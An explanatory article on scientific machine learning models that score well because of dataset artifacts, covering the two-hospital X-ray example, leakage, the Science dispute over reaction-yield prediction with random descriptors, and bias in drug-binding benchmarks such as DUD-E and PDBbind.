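# Scientific machine learning models that succeeded for the wrong reasons

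## What counts as succeeding for the wrong reasons

A machine learning model succeeds for the wrong reasons when it scores well on a test largely because of some accident of the dataset, such as which hospital took an image, which laboratory made a compound or how a program cleaned the files. Its answers match the recorded ones, but it has not learned the intended relationship. Researchers have published such models in chemistry, for predicting how well a reaction will run, and in materials science, for choosing compounds worth making. They have also published them in medicine, where a model can identify pneumonia in a set of X-rays without having learned how the disease changes a lung's appearance.

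### How a model gets its score

Most of these models are supervised, meaning they learn from examples with known answers. Each example pairs an input x (an X-ray, a molecule's structure) with an answer y (ill or well, a measured yield). During training, an algorithm gradually adjusts the many numbers in a general-purpose formula so that its output moves closer to the known answers. A formula with enough adjustable numbers can memorise its training examples, so success on them is weak evidence that it will work on new ones. Researchers therefore hold some examples back as a test set and score the finished model on those. They usually choose the test examples at random, which is called a random split.

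Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, set out what such a score measures. For a model f and a test set of n examples, the measured error is the average

R̂(f) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ),

where ℓ is the penalty for answering f(xᵢ) when the truth is yᵢ, for instance 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. What researchers want to know is the expected error, R(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)], the average penalty over the whole population that the examples came from. The measured error is a sound estimate of it on three conditions: the test data had no influence on the model, the examples are independent draws from one fixed distribution, and there are enough of them. Keeping the test data away from the model is harder than it sounds. LORIA's *Estimating the risk with a test sample*, an online text from a French computing laboratory, extends the rule to the tuning of hyperparameters,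 the settings that a researcher chooses around the training itself.

Held-out tests have a good record. Freiesleben and Zezulka recount that DARPA, the American defence research agency, made them the norm in artificial intelligence in the late 1980s, after researchers had spent years promising working translation and vision systems without delivering them. The practice later spread to the sciences. John Jumper and Demis Hassabis shared in a Nobel Prize in 2024 for protein structure models that had far outperformed earlier methods on the CASP benchmark.

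### When both sets carry the same artifact

Good test results guarantee performance only on further examples from the same distribution. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) illustrate this with a toy problem in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*. They trained a small neural network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In every training picture, the stars were at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but it did no better than chance when the researchers moved the shapes, because it had learned position instead of shape. At least three rules solve the original problem, based on shape, position, or the number of white pixels, since the moons are smaller. No test on pictures from the same source can show which rule the network learned.

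Position here is a *shortcut*, a pattern that predicts the right answer in a dataset but is not the relationship the model's makers claim it learned. It is also a *dataset artifact*, a regularity that comes from how people collected, selected or processed the data and not from the thing under study. Shortcuts are often dataset artifacts, but some come from the world. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) gives the example of a model that sorts birds into landbirds and waterbirds. If only the waterbird photographs carry a photographer's signature, sampling has created the link between signatures and waterbirds. Water in the background also predicts waterbirds, but that link exists in nature. Whether the background counts as a shortcut depends on the task, since someone classifying habitats would want the model to use it.

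An artifact in the data can raise a model's score a great deal. *Benchmarking Time-localized Explanations for Audio Classification Models* (2025) deliberately added coughs to a set of emotional speech recordings, but only to the "happy" ones. The AUC for "happy" rose from 0.761 to 0.943. AUC is the chance that a model scores a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect. Training on four recording sessions and testing on a fifth did not prevent the increase, because the coughs were in all five.

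The problem is often named after Clever Hans, a horse in Berlin in the early 1900s that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping a hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst reports in *Clever Hans* that the horse tapped the number on a card correctly in 98% of trials when the questioner knew the number and in 8% when nobody present did. Hans was responding to tiny, involuntary movements of the questioner's head. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) applied the name to machine learning. As retold in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026), its example was an image classifier that recognised horses by a copyright tag on the photographs.

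### A worked example with two hospitals

Suppose two hospitals, North and South, each contribute X-rays of 1,000 patients. At North 900 patients are ill, and at South 100 are. Only North's machine prints a small mark in the corner of every X-ray. A model that answers "ill" when the mark is there and "well" otherwise will be right about 900 patients at each hospital, an accuracy of 90%.

Its AUC is also 0.90. For a randomly chosen ill patient and well patient, the chance that the ill one comes from North and the well one from South is 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%, and the model ranks these pairs correctly. In another 18% of pairs, both patients come from the same hospital and their scores tie, which counts as half a success. The AUC is therefore 0.81 + 0.09 = 0.90.

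| Test data | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| North and South pooled | 90% | 0.90 |
| North alone | 90% | 0.50 |
| South alone | 90% | 0.50 |
| A new hospital without the mark, half its patients ill | 50% | 0.50 |
| North and South after their illness rates swap | 10% | 0.10 |

Within either hospital, every patient gets the same score, so the AUC drops to 0.5. Accuracy there stays at 90%, because calling everyone ill is right nine times in ten where nine in ten patients are ill. *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2022) lists this among the recurring faults of published work, since a model gets high accuracy on imbalanced data by always giving the more common answer.

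In this example the hospital is a *confounder*, a third factor linked to both the input (through the mark) and the answer (through the illness rate). A random split doesn't remove it. If the researchers randomly set aside 400 of the 2,000 patients for testing, about half will come from each hospital, and the measured accuracy will very probably be within about three points of 90%. Using a million patients would only make the estimate of 90% more precise.

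The general statement is short. Let A be the artifact and Y the answer, and suppose that the model depends on its input only through A, so that f(X) = g(A). Under the distribution P that produced the data, the error is

R_P(f) = P(g(A) ≠ Y) = ε,

which is small whenever A tracks Y closely. Under another distribution Q the error is Q(g(A) ≠ Y), and a small ε is no guide to it. If A carries no information about Y under Q and the two answers are equally common, the error is 1/2. If the link reverses, it is 1 − ε. For the two hospitals these errors are 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. The test set comes from P, so it estimates ε, and estimates it correctly.

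*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* gives two reasons from earlier research why a model might learn the mark when the film also shows a lung: models tend to learn whichever pattern is easier, and they tend to rely on a shortcut when the relevant features are noisier than the spurious ones. To see the effect of noise, suppose the lung shows a genuine sign of disease that is correct for 85% of ill patients and 85% of well patients at both hospitals. Among North's patients whose lungs look healthy, 135 are ill (15% of 900) and 85 are well (85% of 100), so "ill" is still the better guess. At South, by the same arithmetic, "well" is the better guess even for patients whose lungs look diseased. A model that maximises accuracy on the pooled data will therefore use the mark and ignore the lung. It will be right for 90% of patients, compared with 85% for a model that uses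 only the lung, although the lung model would keep its 85% at a new hospital.

Geirhos and colleagues describe a similar real case, in which a pneumonia classifier had learned to identify hospital systems almost perfectly and could predict pneumonia fairly well from each hospital's rate of the disease.

### Leakage and baselines

*Leakage* means that information about the test answers reaches the model during training or through its inputs. *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023), the journal version of the Princeton survey, sorts leakage into eight types. Some are textbook errors, such as having no test set, leaving duplicates in both the training and test sets, or choosing the input variables using all the data, including the test set. Others take knowledge of the field to spot. One model predicted high blood pressure from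 inputs that included the use of blood pressure drugs. Another was supposed to predict gene mutations from tissue images of new patients, but its training and test sets contained images from the same patients.

Kapoor and Narayanan define leakage more broadly, as any spurious relationship that arises from collecting, sampling or processing the data, which would include the two-hospital case. The narrower definition is useful because it separates cases with different consequences. When test answers leak, the score can overstate how well the model does even on new data of the same kind. The mark on North's films violates none of the three conditions for a valid test, and the 90% is accurate for those two hospitals in those proportions. Some cases are borderline, such as a 2020 *Nature* study on microbes in tumours, in which data processing encoded the diagnosis in the inputs. The study was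 cited more than 600 times before anyone found the error, according to AI Snake Oil's *Introducing the REFORMS checklist for ML-based science*.

By 2023 Kapoor and Narayanan's survey had found 22 papers that reported leakage in 17 fields, affecting 294 publications. Their running list, Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, had reached 648 publications in 30 fields by May 2024. These counts do not show how common leakage is, because the publications were not a random sample. Kapoor and Narayanan regard their count as a lower bound, since most of the reviews behind it checked only the text of papers and not the code.

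A *baseline* is a simple predictor that a model must beat before its score means anything. The weakest kind always gives the most common answer. A more demanding kind uses only the suspected shortcut. If the hospital's name alone gets 90%, a large network's 91% is little evidence that it learned anything about lungs. Errors can also inflate a model's lead over a baseline. Kapoor and Narayanan checked 12 papers on predicting civil war. Four claimed that complex models beat logistic regression, a decades-old method that turns a weighted sum of the inputs into a probability, and all four contained leakage. With the errors corrected, the complex models did no better than logistic regression in three of the papers, and in the fourth their lead in AUC shrank from 0.14 to 0.01.

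### Three claims behind one score

Readers often take a high test score as support for three claims at once. The weakest is that the model predicts well on more data like its own. A stronger claim is that it predicts well on new kinds of data, such as data from another hospital or on another class of molecule. The strongest is that it has learned the mechanism, so that its success is evidence about how lungs or reactions work. Only the first claim is true of the mark-based model. Freiesleben and Zezulka summarize the logic as M ∧ A → I, meaning that a measurement M supports an inference I only together with assumptions A. Their three conditions for a valid test supply the assumptions for the first claim. The other two claims each need their own argument and evidence.

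A model can also predict well on new data without having learned the mechanism. A model that diagnosed infection from body temperature might work in every hospital in a country but fail on patients who had just taken a fever-reducing drug, because it would have learned to detect fever, which is a consequence of infection.

In *Clever Materials*, a study of shortcuts in materials data, Jablonka (2026) accepts that a good predictor is useful whatever it has learned, provided it is used only to predict on similar data. Jablonka asks researchers to separate that goal from evidence of chemical understanding, and to treat benchmark accuracy as ambiguous until they have tested rival explanations for it. But even on similar data, a high score doesn't always make a model useful. A doctor at North chooses only among North's patients, and the model with the pooled AUC of 0.90 cannot rank one of them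 above another.

Even if a shortcut could fully explain a model's score, the model may not have used it. Geirhos and colleagues recommend simple baselines as a check, but add that a strong baseline score does not show that neural networks are incapable of the real task. To find out which pattern a model relies on, researchers have to break the link between the artifact and the answer, as Pfungst did by keeping the number from the questioner.

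### How this differs from fraud and from code that cannot be rerun

Succeeding for the wrong reasons differs from fraud, which requires someone who knows that the evidence is false. The measurements are genuine, the researchers usually believe their claim, and they report the number the computer produced. On the Princeton University site, Kapoor and Narayanan write that such a failure does not necessarily make a claim wrong. They say the evidence may fall short of the accepted standard, or the claim may hold in fewer circumstances than the researchers asserted. They also do not treat the failure as a sign of carelessness, and Narayanan reports several in his own work.

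A model that succeeded for the wrong reasons can still be computationally reproducible, meaning that other people can run the original code on the original data and get the same results. The mark-based model would pass that check every time, because rerunning the code also repeats any error in the analysis. Kapoor and Narayanan therefore call a finding reproducible only if the code and data are available and the analysis is correct. Access is still very important in practice. Nobody could have found the errors in the four civil war papers by reading them, and the two researchers needed the shared code and data to trace each one.

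## Reaction yields predicted from random numbers

In April 2018 the journal *Science* published a model that predicted the yields of a chemical reaction from calculated properties of the molecules. In November it published a comment by two other researchers, who replaced those properties with random numbers and lost almost no accuracy. The experiment behind the model covered a complete grid of combinations, so simple arithmetic can explain how random numbers could succeed.

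### The plate experiment

The reaction is the Buchwald–Hartwig coupling, in which a palladium catalyst joins the nitrogen of one molecule to an aromatic ring of another. The second molecule, called an aryl halide, starts with a halogen atom, such as chlorine or bromine, on that ring. The mixture also needs a base and a ligand, a molecule that binds to the palladium and adjusts its reactivity. Drug makers use the coupling widely, but it tends to work poorly when a molecule contains an isoxazole, a five-membered ring in which nitrogen and oxygen are adjacent.

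In *Predicting reaction performance in C–N cross-coupling using machine learning*, Ahneman, Estrada and colleagues set out to predict how much different isoxazoles interfere with the reaction. They worked in Abigail Doyle's laboratory at Princeton and at the drug company Merck. Building isoxazoles into hundreds of drug-like molecules would have taken too long, so the group added them to the reaction mixture as separate ingredients, or additives. A robot ran the reaction in three plates of 1,536 wells, using every combination of 15 aryl halides, 4 ligands, 3 bases and 23 additives, which made 4,140 reactions, or 4,608 with controls. About 30% gave no product, and the yields of the rest were spread quite evenly over the range.

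Later studies use 3,955 of these reactions. Haywood, Redshaw and colleagues explain in *Kernel Methods for Predicting Yields of Chemical Reactions* that the Princeton group dropped additive 7 because its properties could not be calculated. The remaining 22 additives make 3,960 combinations, five of which have no data, according to *Scientific feedback reveals productive regimes beyond training conventions* (2025).

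The inputs were 120 descriptors per reaction, which quantum chemistry software computed from the molecules' structures. They included the energies of electron orbitals, the electric charge on particular atoms, and NMR shifts, which reflect the electrons around an atom's nucleus. The best model was a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. Each tree sorts the reactions by a series of yes-or-no questions about their descriptors.

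The group measured accuracy partly by R², defined as

R² = 1 − Σ(yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² / Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²,

where yᵢ is a measured yield, ŷᵢ the prediction and ȳ the mean yield. A perfect model scores 1, and one that always predicts the mean scores 0. With a random 70% of the reactions for training and 30% for testing, the forest reached an R² of 0.92, with a root-mean-square error of 7.8 percentage points of yield. It also seemed to work on new molecules. After training on the additives from the first two plates, it predicted yields for the eight additives on Plate 3 with an R² of 0.83 and an error of 11.3 points. Ahneman and colleagues took this as a sign that the descriptors captured how the additives affect the reaction.

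### Random numbers as name tags

Kangway Chuang, a postdoctoral researcher in Michael Keiser's laboratory at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), read the paper when it first appeared online. Within days he found flaws in key graphs and tables, according to the UCSF School of Pharmacy's *Training computers to think more like scientists*. Chuang and Keiser helped the Princeton group fix minor bugs in its code, and an erratum followed. They then ran a *negative control*, a test that removes the claimed signal so that any good score must come from something else.

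In *Comment on “Predicting reaction performance in C–N cross-coupling using machine learning”*, Chuang and Keiser replaced each molecule's descriptors with random numbers drawn from a bell curve. The random forest still reached an R² of 0.91 with an error of 7.9 points, according to *When Yield Prediction Does Not Yield Prediction* (Voinarovska, Kabeshov and colleagues, 2023). One-hot encoding, which only marks each ingredient as present or absent, did about as well. Chuang and Keiser concluded that the experiment could not distinguish a model trained on chemical features from one trained on random values.

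The random numbers worked because each molecule had the same ones in every reaction. If additive 11 was assigned 0.31 and −1.20, every reaction with additive 11 had those two values and no other reaction did. The numbers therefore identify the molecule without describing anything about it. A decision tree can pick out additive 11 by testing whether the second number is below, say, −1.1, and then predict from the yields of the training reactions that meet that condition.

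In general, let c(m) be the code for molecule m. If no two molecules share a code, any rule f(m) that depends on which molecule is present can be rewritten as a rule g(c(m)) that depends only on the code. Chemical descriptors are also a code in this sense. They differ from random numbers in that similar molecules get similar values, but this matters little when the model has already seen plenty of yields for every molecule. In a full grid, it has:

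| Component | How many | Reactions containing each | Of those, in a 70% training set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | 22 | 180 | about 126 |
| Aryl halide | 15 | 264 | about 185 |
| Ligand | 4 | 990 | about 693 |
| Base | 3 | 1,320 | about 924 |

An average over 126 reactions is quite precise. An error of 7.8 points at an R² of 0.92 implies that yields have a standard deviation of about 28 points (7.8/√0.08). If the 126 reactions were random draws, their mean yield would have a standard error of about 2.5 points (28/√126).

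The forest can also learn how components behave together, because combinations recur. Each pairing of an additive with a halide occurs in 12 reactions, about eight of them in the training set. For each test reaction, 40 others in the grid differ in only one component: 21 in the additive, 14 in the halide, three in the ligand and two in the base. About 28 of these are in the training set. A high score therefore shows that the model can fill gaps in a table, which requires no knowledge of chemistry. This has some practical value, since a chemist could run part of a grid and predict the rest.

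For a new additive, there are no yields to average. A random split never tests this case, since the chance that all 180 of an additive's reactions land in the test set is 0.3¹⁸⁰, or about 1 in 10⁹⁴. The Plate 3 test did use new additives, and the models without chemistry again scored about as well as the chemical model. When Chuang and Keiser tested on Plate 2 instead, the chemical model's R² fell to 0.19.

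### The Princeton group's reply

Estrada, Ahneman and colleagues (2018) replied in a *Response to Comment* in the same issue of *Science*. They accepted that a random split lets a model learn each ingredient's reactivity from any kind of label. They wrote that such a test could show only that the random forest beats other algorithms. But they denied that this made the descriptors meaningless, and argued that the right test was to predict yields for unseen molecules, where labels cannot help.

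They shuffled the yields, retrained the chemical model and got an R² of −0.01, which they took to show that the model encodes meaningful information. This test rules out a score produced by pure chance, but it doesn't bear on the dispute. A model trained on random codes should also score about zero on shuffled yields, because shuffling also destroys the link between a molecule's identity and its yield.

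Six of the eight additives on Plate 3 gave average yields that rose and fell together, so a model could do well by predicting the average yield of the training additives for each combination of halide, ligand and base. Four of the 23 additives were poisons that cut yields sharply, and all four happened to be on Plate 2, so a model tested on that plate had been trained on none of them. When the group moved one poison into the training set and put an ordinary additive in its place, the chemical model's R² rose from 0.19 to 0.64. Removing a poison from the test set also made the test easier, but the one-hot model scored only 0.19 on the same revised test.

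They then built 14 test sets by replacing one, two or three of the poisons on Plate 2. The chemical model's R² averaged 0.63 and the one-hot model's averaged 0.36, a difference they reported as statistically significant. The advantage came mainly from extreme yields, as one would expect if a one-hot model can only predict an average. For additive 16, a mild poison on Plate 3, the chemical model had an R² of 0.90 and the one-hot model had 0.31.

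The size of the advantage depends heavily on the comparison. Estrada and colleagues also trained a forest that received no information about the additive, and it scored 0.54. Descriptors of the additive raised that score by 0.09, while labels for it lowered the score. This is probably because a model with labels learns to associate low yields with the particular poisons in its training set, and treats any new additive as harmless. The 14 test sets were also variations on a single plate, so they shared many reactions and were far from independent. In a more balanced design, the group ranked the additives by average yield and spread them over four test sets, with the best and worst additives always in training. The chemical model scored 0.69 in this design and the one-hot model scored 0.61, though the second figure appears only in a note at the end of the reply.

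Another note concedes that it is hard to tell whether the random forest used the descriptors for the bases and ligands as chemical information or only as labels. Three bases and four ligands provide very few points from which to learn a chemical trend.

### What each side established

Chuang and Keiser showed that neither score in the original paper was evidence that the model had learned chemistry, but they did not show that it had learned none. Keiser said in the UCSF School of Pharmacy article that the result didn't mean chemical features play no part in how reactions turn out, only that this study "has failed to prove it". The reply then supplied some of the missing proof, using tests that were not in the original paper. Olexandr Isayev, a chemist outside the dispute, told Chemistry World that the truth was "probably somewhere in between".

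The Princeton group also had evidence that did not depend on the test score. Four of the random forest's five most important descriptors were properties of the additive, and together they suggested that harmful isoxazoles attract electrons. Ahneman and colleagues guessed that palladium was inserting itself into the nitrogen–oxygen bond of these isoxazoles, which would divert it from the intended reaction. They mixed a palladium compound with two isoxazoles, chosen because they had the smallest and largest NMR shifts at the carbon atom known as C3. The isoxazole with the largest shift reacted within an hour and competed about equally with an aryl bromide for the palladium, while the other did not react.

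A model built on random numbers could not have led to this experiment. But the experiment is evidence about isoxazoles, and it would be just as strong if a chemist had thought of it without the model, as the paper acknowledges. The ranking of descriptors was also open to question, because Chuang and Keiser showed that random forests can favour some descriptors for reasons unrelated to chemistry. The Princeton group repeated the ranking with a type of forest designed to avoid this bias, and the C3 shift was still among the top five.

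Doyle's group published a stricter assessment of its own work in *Predicting Reaction Yields via Supervised Learning* (Żurański, Martinez Alvarado and colleagues, 2021). The group credited the "valuable exchange" with Chuang and Keiser for a change of method. They now used a *grouped split*, which keeps all the data from one molecule together in either the training set or the test set. They held out each of the 22 additives in turn, with all 180 of its reactions, and compared the models with two baselines. One was a random forest with random features. The other used no machine learning and averaged the yields of the training reactions that had the same halide, ligand and base as the test reaction.

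The chemical forest was the only model that significantly beat both. Its lead over random features was 2–6%, which the group said "will not make the model more useful for prediction". Its error for individual additives ranged from 5 to 25 points. When the group replaced the descriptors of one component at a time with random numbers, accuracy fell significantly only when that component was the additive. On a second dataset from the same laboratory, with 740 reactions of 37 alcohols, no model significantly beat any other, including the plain average.

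The new analysis also changed the chemical explanation. The forest's predicted yields jumped for additives with a C3 shift above 150 ppm, which mostly have no hydrogen on that carbon, whereas the poisons tended to have one. Żurański and colleagues therefore proposed that palladium first inserts into the ring, and that an isoxazole with a hydrogen on C3 can then rearrange into another compound. They tested the compound that one of the poisons would form, and it severely inhibited the coupling. A large C3 shift, which in 2018 had been linked to the isoxazole that reacted with palladium, was now linked to the additives that did less harm. The descriptor's importance evidently could not establish the mechanism or the direction of the effect, which only laboratory work could determine.

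### Testing other unseen components

Additives were an easy component to hold out, because most of them affect the yield less than the halide does. Haywood and colleagues tested unseen halides too, again ranking the molecules by average yield so that training and test sets covered a similar range. They compared the random forest with support vector regression, which predicts from the similarity between examples. They also tried structural fingerprints, which record the small groups of atoms that a molecule contains and need no quantum chemistry. The average R² values were:

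| Model and inputs | Unseen additives | Unseen halides |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest, quantum chemical descriptors | 0.68 | 0.20 |
| Random forest, one-hot labels | 0.59 | −0.04 |
| Support vector regression, quantum chemical descriptors | 0.47 | 0.41 |
| Support vector regression, one-hot labels | 0.68 | 0.35 |
| Support vector regression, structural fingerprints | 0.70 | 0.69 |

On unseen additives, a better algorithm trained on bare labels matched the forest trained on chemical descriptors. Comparing that forest only with a one-hot forest would have credited the descriptors with an advantage that disappears against a different baseline. On unseen halides, fingerprints scored about twice as high as labels, which is much better evidence that structural information can help. But when Haywood and colleagues held out a whole type of halide, such as all the chlorides, even the best models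 had a negative average R², meaning that they did worse than always guessing the mean. Voinarovska and colleagues found a similar weakness when they held out one halide at a time. Their model did moderately well on reactive halides and worse on less reactive ones such as the chlorides.

The dataset remains a standard benchmark, and many papers still report results on random splits. *Multimodal Transformer-based Model for Buchwald-Hartwig and Suzuki-Miyaura Reaction Yield Prediction* (2022) reports an R² of 0.96 for its own model and 0.89 for one-hot labels, so most of that 0.96 can be reached without any chemical information. *Reaction classification and yield prediction using the differential reaction fingerprint DRFP* describes the usual benchmark, which has four test sets of unseen additives as well as ten random splits. *Uni-Mol3* (2025), a large model pre-trained on other reactions,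 came first on 11 of 12 measures across those four sets, and the paper cites this as evidence of excellent generalisation. But every halide, ligand and base in those sets also appears in the training data. *Transfer learning for a foundational chemistry model* holds out each of those components too.

A model that passes all these tests has still been tested on only one amine and one laboratory's plates. Voinarovska and colleagues report that a model called YieldGNN had an R² of 0.957 on plate data and 0.049 on the varied reactions in the electronic notebooks of the drug company AstraZeneca. *Robust Out-of-Distribution Prediction of Buchwald-Hartwig Reactions* describes an attempt to close that gap by combining published plate data with new experiments. Its test included running reactions under conditions the model had recommended, whose yields had not yet been measured.

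## Drug-binding models that did not need the binding site

Drug-binding models can succeed by recognising the drug or the protein without working out how the two fit together, much as the yield models in the *Science* dispute could score well by recognising a reaction's ingredients. Researchers have shown this by deleting the protein from the input, searching the training data for near-copies of the test cases, and disrupting the part of the protein where the drug binds.

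### What the models predict

Most drugs are small molecules that bind to a pocket on a protein and change what the protein does. Biochemists call such a molecule a ligand, and the bound pair a complex. A model may predict whether a ligand binds a given protein, how strongly, or where it sits.

Researchers usually measure binding strength, or affinity, by the dissociation constant K, the concentration of ligand at which half of the protein molecules have a ligand bound. Because K varies widely, they work with pK = −log₁₀ K. A ligand with a K of one billionth of a mole per litre has a pK of 9, and each unit of pK is a tenfold difference in strength.

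To judge a predicted position, or pose, they superimpose the predicted protein on the real one and compute the root-mean-square deviation of the ligand's n atoms,

RMSD = √[(1/n) Σ |rᵢ − r̂ᵢ|²],

where rᵢ is the true position of atom i and r̂ᵢ the predicted one. By convention, a pose is correct if the RMSD is below 2 ångströms, slightly more than the length of a bond between two carbon atoms.

Docking, the older computer method, tries many positions of the ligand in a known pocket and scores each with a formula for forces such as electrical attraction. It is fast enough to screen hundreds of millions of molecules, but its scores correlate only weakly with measured affinity. Machine learning models are meant to predict affinity better by learning from examples what makes a ligand fit the pocket. A model that has learned this should fail when the pocket is missing from its input.

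### Non-binders that looked different

Training a model to separate binders from non-binders requires examples of both. Chemists publish many binders but few failures, so a widely used dataset called DUD-E uses decoys, which are molecules presumed not to bind. It covers 102 proteins, or targets, with 22,886 proven binders and over a million decoys.

The makers matched the decoys to the binders in general physical properties, such as size, so that a model could not use these to separate the two groups. To avoid picking decoys that actually bind, they ranked the candidates for each binder by structural similarity to it and threw out the most similar 75%. This made such mistakes rarer, but it also guaranteed that decoys and binders would differ in structure, whatever the protein looked like.

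In *Hidden bias in the DUD-E dataset leads to misleading performance*, Chen, Cruz and colleagues (2019) tested whether neural networks had been using that difference. They used a docking program to generate the poses, then gave the network each complex as a cube 24 ångströms wide, divided into small cells, with separate channels for 16 types of protein atom and 19 types of ligand atom. For each target, they trained a network on half of the binders and 500 decoys, then tested it on the other half and 500 more decoys. The average AUC was 0.98.

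They then ran an ablation, which removes or blanks part of the input to test whether performance depends on it. They replaced the whole protein with the same single dummy atom every time and retrained the networks. The average AUC was again 0.98, and the typical difference for a target was 0.001. When they removed the protein only at test time, from networks trained with it, the AUC changed by 0.0006 on average and by 0.027 at most.

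On its own, this result is less damaging than it looks. Each network dealt with one target, so the protein was the same in every example and could help only through the ligand's position relative to it. Chemists also find it useful to search for new binders among molecules that resemble known ones. The more telling experiment used a network trained on ten targets and tested on the other 92, so the protein varied. The network scored 0.80 both with and without the protein.

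Chen and colleagues traced the scores to two sources. The first is analogue bias, which arises because ligands of the same protein tend to resemble each other. A simple baseline that labels each molecule by its most similar training molecules scored above 0.90 on 97 of the 102 targets. The second is decoy bias, a pattern created by the rule used to select decoys. Networks each trained on the ligands of one of 11 unrelated proteins all separated the binders of an enzyme called COMT from its decoys with an AUC above 0.9, and the one trained on ligands of an HIV enzyme reached 0.998. Their training molecules were about equally unlike COMT's binders and its decoys, so resemblance to known binders cannot explain the result.

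To remove decoy bias, the group built a second test in which the decoys for each target were proven binders of the other 101 proteins. They docked all of these into the target and kept up to 50 from each protein, those with the best docking scores. The average AUCs for networks that received only the ligand were:

| Network trained on ligands of | Original decoys | Binders of other proteins as decoys |
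|---|---|---|
| The same target | 0.983 | 0.927 |
| A target with a similar function | 0.835 | 0.682 |
| A target with a different function | 0.618 | 0.500 |

Neither bias can help in the bottom right cell, and the score there equals chance. The score for the same target stays high because its ligands still resemble each other. The network trained on ten targets *with* the protein also fell to about chance on the new decoys, so it had learned nothing about fit that carried over to other proteins. The new decoys are a hard test, though, because a docking program picked them for seeming to fit, and a few may actually bind.

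AutoDock Vina, an ordinary docking program, averaged 0.725 on the original DUD-E, so the ten-target network's 0.80 would have looked like an improvement over docking, even though the network did not use the protein. Chen and colleagues also tested two published networks, Gnina and Pafnucy, whose training data did not include DUD-E's decoys. Gnina averaged 0.709 and Pafnucy 0.632, no better than Vina. Chen and colleagues advised against using DUD-E to develop machine learning methods.

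### Near-copies of the test cases

Gnina and Pafnucy were trained on PDBbind, a database of complexes with a known three-dimensional structure and a measured affinity. It contains no decoys, so decoy bias cannot arise. The usual test for models trained on it is CASF-2016, a set of 285 complexes covering 57 proteins with five ligands each. Valsson and colleagues (2025), in *Narrowing the gap between machine learning scoring functions and free energy perturbation*, point out that CASF's makers sampled it from PDBbind so that each group of similar proteins would have test cases. Researchers remove the test complexes from the training data, but very similar complexes remain.

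Graber, Stockinger and colleagues (2025), in *Resolving data bias improves generalization in binding affinity prediction*, counted those relatives. They compared every test complex with all of the roughly 19,000 complexes in PDBbind and flagged a training complex as a near-copy if it met three conditions:

TM > 0.8,  T + (1 − d) > 0.8,  |ΔpK| ≤ 1.

TM measures how well the two protein shapes overlap, and T measures how much structure the two ligands share. Both range from 0 to 1. The distance in ångströms between the ligands once the proteins are superimposed is d, and ΔpK is the difference in affinity. Two ligands with a T of 0.6 therefore count only if they lie within 0.8 ångströms of each other, while nearly identical ligands may lie a little further apart. Nearly 600 pairs met the conditions, involving 49% of the test complexes.

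The group removed these near-copies, along with any training complex that had almost the same ligand as a test complex and a similar affinity, even if their proteins differed. This removed 711 complexes, about 4% of the training data. They then removed another 1,451 that largely duplicated each other and named the result PDBbind CleanSplit.

To see how well copying could do, they wrote a predictor that learns nothing. It finds the five training complexes most similar to each test complex and averages their affinities. Its predictions had a Pearson correlation of 0.716 with the measured values (1 is a perfect straight-line relationship and 0 is none), competitive with some published neural networks. Matching on the ligand alone gave 0.707. On CleanSplit, these correlations fell to 0.653 and 0.625.

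Those falls are modest, and 0.653 is still well above zero, so some crude patterns evidently predict affinity even without near-copies. One is size, since larger ligands tend to bind more strongly. In *MIRAGE*, Yazdani-Jahromi, Padhi and Garibay (2026) found that molecular weight alone gave a correlation of 0.436 on another PDBbind benchmark, as high as those of many published models on its leaderboard.

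The filter removes similar complexes only when their affinities agree. Graber and colleagues kept the others because a small change to a ligand sometimes alters its affinity greatly, and a model should see such cases. As a result, the closest matches left in the training data tend to have misleading affinities, so a predictor that copies them will do somewhat worse on CleanSplit than it would after a filter that ignored affinity.

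The group next tried to retrain the leading neural networks on the cleaned data, and managed it for only two, Pafnucy and GenScore. They compared these with their own model, GEMS. The errors below are root-mean-square errors on CASF-2016, in pK units:

| Predictor | Trained on PDBbind | Trained on CleanSplit |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the five most similar complexes | 1.517 | 1.648 |
| Pafnucy | 1.046 | 1.484 |
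| GEMS | 1.223 | 1.308 |
| GEMS without the protein | 1.424 | 1.572 |

Pafnucy's error went from the best published on this test to not much better than that of the averaging rule. GenScore's error rose far less, to 1.362. Graber and colleagues conclude that leakage largely drives the performance of existing models. That fits Pafnucy well but GenScore less so, and two models are a small sample. Their conclusion does have independent support. In *Leak Proof PDBBind*, Li, Guan and colleagues (2024) had already divided the database so that similar proteins and ligands stayed on the same side of the split, and retrained four other scoring methods. *HonestAffinity* (Wei, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that several published models lose 0.10 to 0.20 in correlation on that split.

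GEMS represents a complex as a network of points, one for each ligand atom and one for each amino acid that lines the pocket, with links between points within 5 ångströms of each other. It also uses features from language models trained on protein sequences and chemical formulas. On the 144 test complexes that never had a near-copy in the training data, GEMS had a lower error after training on CleanSplit (1.367) than on the larger original dataset (1.483). Removing repetitive examples apparently helped it with unfamiliar complexes.

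When the group removed the protein from GEMS's input and retrained the model on CleanSplit, the error rose from 1.308 to 1.572. They take this as a sign that GEMS relies on a genuine understanding of how proteins and ligands interact. The ablation supports only the weaker claim that GEMS uses some information about the protein. That information could be just the protein's family, because some families have tighter-binding ligands on average. Yazdani-Jahromi and colleagues ran the opposite ablation, giving a random forest the protein but no ligand. Its correlation was about 0.64 on random splits of PDBbind-derived data, and between 0.25 and 0.33 when they held out whole protein families.

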